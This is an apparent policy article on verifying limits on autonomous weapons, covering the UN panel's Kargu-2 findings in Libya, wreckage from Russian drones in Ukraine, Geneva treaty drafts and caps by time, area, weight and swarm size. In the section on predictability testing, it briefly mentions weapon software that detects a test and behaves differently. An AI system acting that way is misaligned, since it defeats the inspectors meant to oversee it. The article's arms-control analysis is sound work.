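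Altmann sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. In 2024, Altmann thought a preventive ban was still possible because armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, but warned that the opportunity might end within a few years. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that select targets without a pilot. A ban would require both countries to give up a capability they are developing.

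### What the UN panel could establish in Libya

Without such records, investigators must rely on wreckage, witnesses and the statements of the people involved. The best-known investigation of this kind concerns the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by STM. In 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government drove commander Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that these systems had been programmed to attack without "data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

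The panel did not say that any particular attack took place without a data link to an operator, or that such an attack killed anyone, though many news reports took its account as the first case of autonomous weapons hunting people. The panel's sentence about programming has no footnote, and its annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

The panel did far better with physical evidence. It listed the transfer of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the embargo, identified on 27 May 2020. To show that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli, it used tracking signals, photographs, a fuel receipt and the testimony of three crew members. Photographs and delivery notes could not show which mode a Kargu was in when it dived.

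Experts disagreed about how to read the panel's account. Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces interviews from the technology site *The Verge*. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used in this way but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had been. He also noted that it was hard to say which weapon had caused which casualties because howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use.

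The Turkish side denied the account. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, who said that people gave the final order but also that Turkey could field an autonomous capability. The head of STM said that an operator had to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, Turkey could have supported these denials with sealed recordings, if it or its Libyan allies had kept any. The treaty would need to specify who keeps the recordings when one state supplies a weapon and another fires it.

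UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argues that people watching from the ground could hardly have known whether the drones had a link, and that even the inside of a weapon does not always reveal what it can do. This is true of the Kargu-2, which has both manual and autonomous modes. It is less true of purpose-built weapons such as the Harpy, which the panel also identified in Libya, because knowing the model reveals much more about how the weapon attacks.

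### Evidence from wreckage in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have learned more, because they often have the weapon itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian strike drone in use around Sumy. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that the drone's key feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for running AI programs.

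Accounts of Russia's V2U drone disagree about whether an operator can control it. CSIS reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need, and concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that operators can take manual control through a SIM card for a Ukrainian mobile network. Both may be right about different versions of the drone. If so, a monitor who examined one wreck and applied the result to every V2U would be wrong about some of the attacks.

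A Ukrainian test in 2024 left even less to examine. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video. Tom's Hardware reports that people had to send piloted drones afterwards to learn what the quadcopters had hit, and that these found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

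Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and that attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The account relies on a manufacturer's claim. If a treaty required a recording of every attack, a missing recording would itself be a violation, and investigators would not have to prove how the drones chose their targets. They would still have to prove that the attack took place and who launched it.

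The most detailed evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flying towards a gas station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot had been in control (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Wreckage from this attack and others in the city contained cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas.

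Each finding has other possible explanations, so the conclusion depends on the combination.

| Finding | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | No pilot was controlling the drone by radio | A fibre-optic cable, or a flight to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an AI computer | The drone could analyse what it saw | Navigation by landmarks, or terminal guidance |
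| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite signals | Nothing else, but this says little about how it chose its target |
| Code that lists propane tanks as a target | The drone could recognise and attack tanks by itself | A function that was not in use on that flight |

The code is the most important evidence because it concerns the choice of target. Investigators could read it only because some drones had failed to explode and the computer was not encrypted. Russia could easily encrypt the next one. Reporters from *The New York Times* saw two of the drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the account of the code comes from officials of Ukraine, a party to the war. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

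Even a complete reading of the code would not settle the legal question of whether people determined the target in advance. People programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and its software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Russia could argue that its personnel had determined the target and that the software chose only the point of impact. If so, the drone might fall under the Geneva text's exclusion for targets that people determine in advance. A critic could reply that nobody had chosen the tanks. Investigators would need the mission orders to see how narrowly the planners had defined the target, and those orders are in Russia.

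A treaty could require every armed drone that carries a camera and a computer able to recognise targets to keep a working link to its operator, by radio or cable. If enough of the drone survived, investigators could then identify a violation, such as a missing antenna, from the wreckage even if the code were encrypted. The rule would not catch a drone that carried a receiver but did not use it.

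## Limits on targets, time, area and numbers

Sealed records can show whether a person ordered an attack, but only if the attacker kept them. States could instead limit properties that outsiders can estimate for themselves, such as a weapon's range, its weight or the number a state owns. These properties are loosely related to autonomy, so a limit on them will cover some harmless weapons and miss some dangerous ones.

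### Two tiers of rules

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons now take a two-tier approach, banning some and restricting the rest. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written before the November 2026 conference, would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons but would face limits on target types, area, duration, situations of use and scale.

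In 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of attacks a system can make autonomously, and would have confined systems to a defined perimeter and to military objects. On 3 September 2026 In den Bosch told delegates that the paragraph containing these measures was in essence the 2023 language, with the clarification needed to make it operational (United Nations transcript).

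Neither the 2023 conclusion nor the December draft gave any figures, so a state that let a weapon search for ten days could say that it had limited the duration.

The first tier has less support. Switzerland wanted the experts' text to keep clear prohibitions alongside the restrictions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last day of the Review Conference, the proposed mandate was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 the text contained neither. The experts will therefore start work in 2027 without any commitment to two tiers. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots complained that this would delay a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

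States can set numerical limits before they agree on a treaty. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed diplomats from all the UN's regional groups for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Stockholm institute SIPRI. They found that the public debate looks like a choice for or against a binding treaty, but that governments privately consider more options. For example, a group of states could promise a maximum search time in a political declaration and add it to a treaty later.

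### What a weapon's design rules out

A weapon's construction limits how long it can operate, how far it can reach and how many attacks it can make. The table gives rough figures for the test weapons, based on published specifications and typical performance.

| Weapon | Longest operation | Furthest reach | Most attacks | What restricts the type of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | As long as the ship supplies power | About 2 km from the ship | About 15, at 100 rounds each | Radar, and software that checks speed and course |
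| Harpy | Under 3 hours | About 500 km | 1 | A seeker that detects only radar signals |
| Small strike drone | About 20 minutes | About 20 km | 1 | Software |
| Anti-personnel mine | Years | One footstep | 1 | Nothing but the pressure on the fuze |

An outsider can check the first three columns without reading any code. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank or a battery, count the rounds in a magazine and time a test flight. Foreign intelligence agencies can estimate much of this from photographs.

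These figures describe the most a weapon could do, whereas the Geneva measures concern what its users allow it to do on a particular mission. A Harpy that can fly 500 kilometres in any direction can reach about 785,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Turkey. If its crew must confine it to 50 square kilometres of desert, that boundary is a software setting, which no one can infer from the munition's size or fuel tank.

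Evidence from a strike can narrow down how long a weapon searched for its target. If a Harpy took off 400 kilometres from the radar it destroyed, it had fuel for at most another 100 kilometres, or about half an hour at 185 kilometres an hour. Investigators who know the takeoff point can conclude that it did not search for longer than that, whatever its crew programmed. If it took off 50 kilometres away, it could have circled for more than two hours, and investigators could not tell whether it had.

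Area is the easiest of these limits to check after an attack, because others can photograph where the weapon hit. The crew could seal the planned boundary and finishing time before launch, as Gubrud and Altmann want states to do with the order to fire. If the weapon then struck ten kilometres outside the boundary, the state would have broken the limit or lost control of the weapon. Investigators would still have to connect the wreckage to that launch, but they would not need to know who chose the target.

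A rule about where weapons may be used could be simpler still. A protocol to the CCW already forbids parties to drop incendiary weapons from aircraft on military targets within a concentration of civilians. Investigators can often recognise such an attack from a video of burning material falling on a town. A similar rule could ban the use of Harpies in cities, since investigators can identify the model from its wreckage. It would work badly for small strike drones, because a drone that chose its own target looks the same in a video as one whose pilot chose it.

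The effect of a limit on the number of attacks depends on what counts as one system. A Harpy can attack only once, but its launch vehicle carries 18. If the system is the munition, every Harpy complies with a limit of one attack. If the system is the vehicle, a single launch order can lead to 18 attacks that nobody individually approved. Small strike drones also attack only once each, so a limit per weapon would not restrict an army that launched 10,000 of them a day.

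The types of target a weapon attacks depend mostly on its software. The Harpy is a partial exception because its seeker cannot detect a bus or a person, but it still relies on a library of signals to distinguish a military radar from one at a civilian airport. A strike drone's camera detects everything in view, so only the software determines whether the drone attacks tanks, ambulances or people.

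### Putting a figure on time

A 1996 protocol to the CCW already sets numerical limits on how long some weapons may act without their user. At least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

Inspectors could test both figures by trial, as with cluster submunitions, although the second would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

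States could set a similar maximum for weapons that search for targets. A three-hour limit would allow the original Harpy but not its successor, the Harpy NG, which the manufacturer advertises as able to fly for nine hours. An inspector could tell the two apart by their fuel capacity and a test flight, without having to settle what "select" means. A mine that stayed active for years would also exceed the limit.

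Air forces would object that they buy the Harpy NG for its nine-hour flight time. Radar crews who know that a munition is overhead have to keep their radars off or risk an attack, so a long flight can protect friendly aircraft even if the munition never dives. If the crews knew that every such munition had to come down after three hours, they could wait until it did. But the attacker could restore much of the effect by sending three munitions one after another, so a time limit would mainly make the tactic more expensive.

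Even so, the limit would reduce the risk that most worries the Red Cross, that users do not know what a weapon will strike, or when and where. A crew can predict civilian traffic near a radar more reliably for the next three hours than for the next nine. If the crew used three munitions in succession, someone would have to decide again before each launch.

### Unpredictable weapons and weapons aimed at people

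The ICRC's two proposed bans are harder to express in physical terms. No part of a weapon is unpredictable by itself, and a frozen program will normally give the same answer to the same picture, but users cannot foresee which pictures the weapon will encounter. The ICRC expects AI to increase unpredictability greatly, particularly when the same input can produce different results.

Inspectors could test a weapon's predictability by asking its owner to forecast results. The owner might declare that the weapon will attack at least 95 of 100 old tanks on a range and no more than one of 100 buses. If it attacked 95 tanks and 12 buses, it would fail. If the owner had forecast 12 buses, the weapon would pass, although using it near a road would probably be unlawful. States would therefore also need to set a maximum error rate. They would also have to account for software that can detect a test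 and behave differently during it.

A treaty could use the warhead as a proxy for whether a weapon aims at people, and forbid autonomous weapons with fragmentation warheads. These warheads scatter pieces of metal over an area and are effective against people in the open, while shaped charges concentrate their force to pierce armour. But the rule would ban the Harpy, which cannot aim at people and uses fragments to destroy a radar's fragile antenna. It would also permit a drone with a shaped charge that dived on a single soldier. Soldiers can change the warhead of a small drone in the field.

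### Banning every armed drone

Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles but thinks it is too late for one. Such a ban would avoid the question of who chooses the target, because a machine gun on any uncrewed vehicle would be a breach. The war in Ukraine has made a ban even harder to achieve, as both armies now use thousands of strike drones.

A full ban would also have a large drawback. It would remove drones whose pilots watch a target for hours before firing, but still allow crewed aircraft that drop bombs after a brief look. It would not cover mines or the Phalanx on a crewed ship.

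Governments could still ban categories that few of them own, such as large uncrewed armed ground vehicles. Armed forces would have less to give up, and these vehicles are hard to hide. Time is running out to ban uncrewed fighter jets, because the United States and China are already testing aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

### How a missile threshold works

The most familiar proxy for a dangerous weapon is the threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-treaty arrangement begun in 1987 through which 35 states coordinate their missile exports. The regime's strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members apply a strong presumption against exporting them.

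The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime wanted to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. They chose a payload threshold of 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much, and a range threshold of 300 kilometres because that was roughly the distance that mattered in a regional nuclear war. These thresholds could be applied without proving what a buyer intended to put in the missile.

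Range and payload can both be estimated from a weapon's size, engine and test flights. Members also consider how a designer could trade one for the other. A drone that carries 400 kilograms for 900 kilometres may be able to carry 500 kilograms for 600 by taking less fuel. If so, it belongs in the strict category, even if the brochure gives only the first pair of figures.

Manufacturers responded by building missiles and drones just below the threshold. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The Indian-Russian BrahMos missile had a declared range of 290 kilometres until India joined the regime in 2016. India then tested longer-range versions. China's Wing Loong II drone carries up to 480 kilograms of weapons.

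The threshold also covered weapons that members wanted to sell. The American Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, can carry far more than 500 kilograms, so it fell into the same category as a ballistic missile. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as belonging to the less strict category. It could do this because each member interprets the rules for itself.

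The regime's strict category would cover none of the four test weapons. The Harpy flies far enough but carries only about 32 kilograms, so it falls into the second category, where members judge each sale case by case. The small strike drone is below every range and payload threshold. The regime still achieved its purpose of making missiles with long range and heavy payloads harder to buy. A threshold for autonomous weapons would have to be based on a different danger, the weapon's ability to choose a target, which does not depend on its size.

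### A cap by weight

Suppose a treaty allows each state 100 armed drones above a given take-off weight. NATO uses 150 kilograms to separate its small and medium classes of drone, so that weight is a natural first choice.

The state in the earlier example has 40 automatic ship guns, 200 radar-hunting munitions like the Harpy and 50,000 small strike drones. Here it also has 60 large missile-armed drones, each with a pilot who chooses every target. A Harpy weighs about 135 kilograms at launch.

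| Drones the treaty counts | Total | Built to choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 kg | 60 | 0 |
| Above 100 kg | 260 | 200 |
| Above 1 kg | 50,260 | 200, plus any strike drone with software that finds vehicles |

With a threshold of 150 kilograms, the state complies, and every drone that the treaty counts has a pilot. The treaty does not count any of the 200 Harpies, because each weighs 15 kilograms less than the threshold. It does not count the Phalanx or the mine at any threshold, because they are not drones. It counts small strike drones only if the threshold is so low that the treaty also counts almost everything else that flies, and most of those aircraft have pilots too.

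Lowering the weight threshold to 100 kilograms brings in the Harpies, which choose their own targets, and puts the state 160 over its limit. The state can choose what to scrap, so it could give up all 60 of its large drones, which have human pilots, and 100 Harpies. That would halve the number of Harpies but raise the share of counted drones that choose their own targets from 77 to 100 per cent. Separate limits for weapons with a radar seeker would prevent this.

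The state could also redesign its weapons. A Harpy with less fuel and a smaller warhead might weigh 95 kilograms and fall outside the cap. It would have a shorter range and do less damage, so the treaty would still have had some effect. The state could instead replace each large drone with several small ones, or call a new munition a cruise missile. It could also store warheads separately, as bomber bases do with bombs, and declare the drones unarmed.

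Drafters can anticipate some counting problems. They could use maximum take-off weight to decide which weapons count, because a rule based on unladen weight, like the one for tanks in the European treaty, would leave out the Harpy's fuel and perhaps its warhead. They could count every drone with weapon mountings as armed. A list of weapon types with photographs would help inspectors, and Altmann suggests adding the size of each uncrewed weapon to the data that states exchange.

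A cap on weapons above 100 kilograms is probably verifiable by Nitze's standard, because a state can exceed it only by building large objects. But the verified number would leave out the 50,000 weapons that one software update could change.

Civilian drones would add work for inspectors. Some crop sprayers weigh more than 100 kilograms when full, and a mechanic could fit one with explosives. Counting them would burden farmers, but a state could keep a legal reserve of airframes if they were left out. If farms had too few drones to matter in a war, the cap could exempt those registered to them, much as chemical inspectors leave small users alone.

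### Limits on swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, which lets one person direct many at once. Zachary Kallenborn, the drone warfare specialist who commented on the Libyan case, has argued that large armed swarms without human control should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill many people and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

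Radar or video can show how many drones arrived, but a treaty that limits the number in one attack also needs a rule on how close together in time and space two groups must be to count as one attack. Without that rule, a state limited to 20 drones per attack could send 100 by launching five groups of 20 from different places a minute apart and saying it had made five attacks.

The number of drones also doesn't show how they were controlled. Light shows have flown more than 10,000 drones from a single computer along routes that people planned beforehand. But 20 drones that each picked their own target would satisfy the limit.

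A minimum ratio of operators to drones would come closer to the purpose. States could require at least one operator for every five drones, so an attack by 100 drones would need 20 operators. An observer would see only the drones, so checking the ratio would again depend on the attacker's records. A limit on launchers would be easier to check, because a truck with 50 tubes is visible from the air and an official can count them. It would restrain the Harpy but not small quadcopters, which soldiers can launch from the ground.

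### What armies say they would lose

According to Altmann, speed is probably the strongest military reason for letting weapons attack by themselves. A few seconds of radio delay and a minute of thought rarely matter against a weak enemy, but against an equally strong one they can mean losing the target or being destroyed first.

Limits on time, area and target type answer this objection better than a rule requiring a person to approve each attack. Within those limits, the weapon can fire as fast as its computer allows, so a Phalanx restricted to fast objects near its ship reacts as quickly as an unrestricted one. On 4 September Turkey accepted the experts' text on the understanding that it does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised (United Nations transcript).

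That reply does not remove Altmann's own worry that, in a crisis, two armies whose machines react to each other in fractions of a second could start fighting before anyone had decided to. A boundary drawn well inside each side's territory would reduce the risk, and satellite images could show whether launchers had moved forward.

Armies may also object that an enemy who knows the limits can predict what the weapons will do. A commander who knows that hostile munitions must stop after three hours will wait, and one who knows the boundary of their area will move outside it. The treaty could make only the maximum public, which the enemy can already estimate from the weapon's size, and let each army keep its settings for a mission secret until after the fighting.

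States that cannot afford an air force have a stronger objection to a cap on drone numbers. A small country facing a larger one may depend on cheap drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers, jets and shells. If each side may have 100 large armed drones but one also has 500 fighter aircraft, the cap favours the stronger side. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe dealt with a similar problem by limiting five kinds of equipment together. A cap on armed drones would probably have to include crewed combat aircraft, so negotiators would be bargaining over the balance of whole armed forces.
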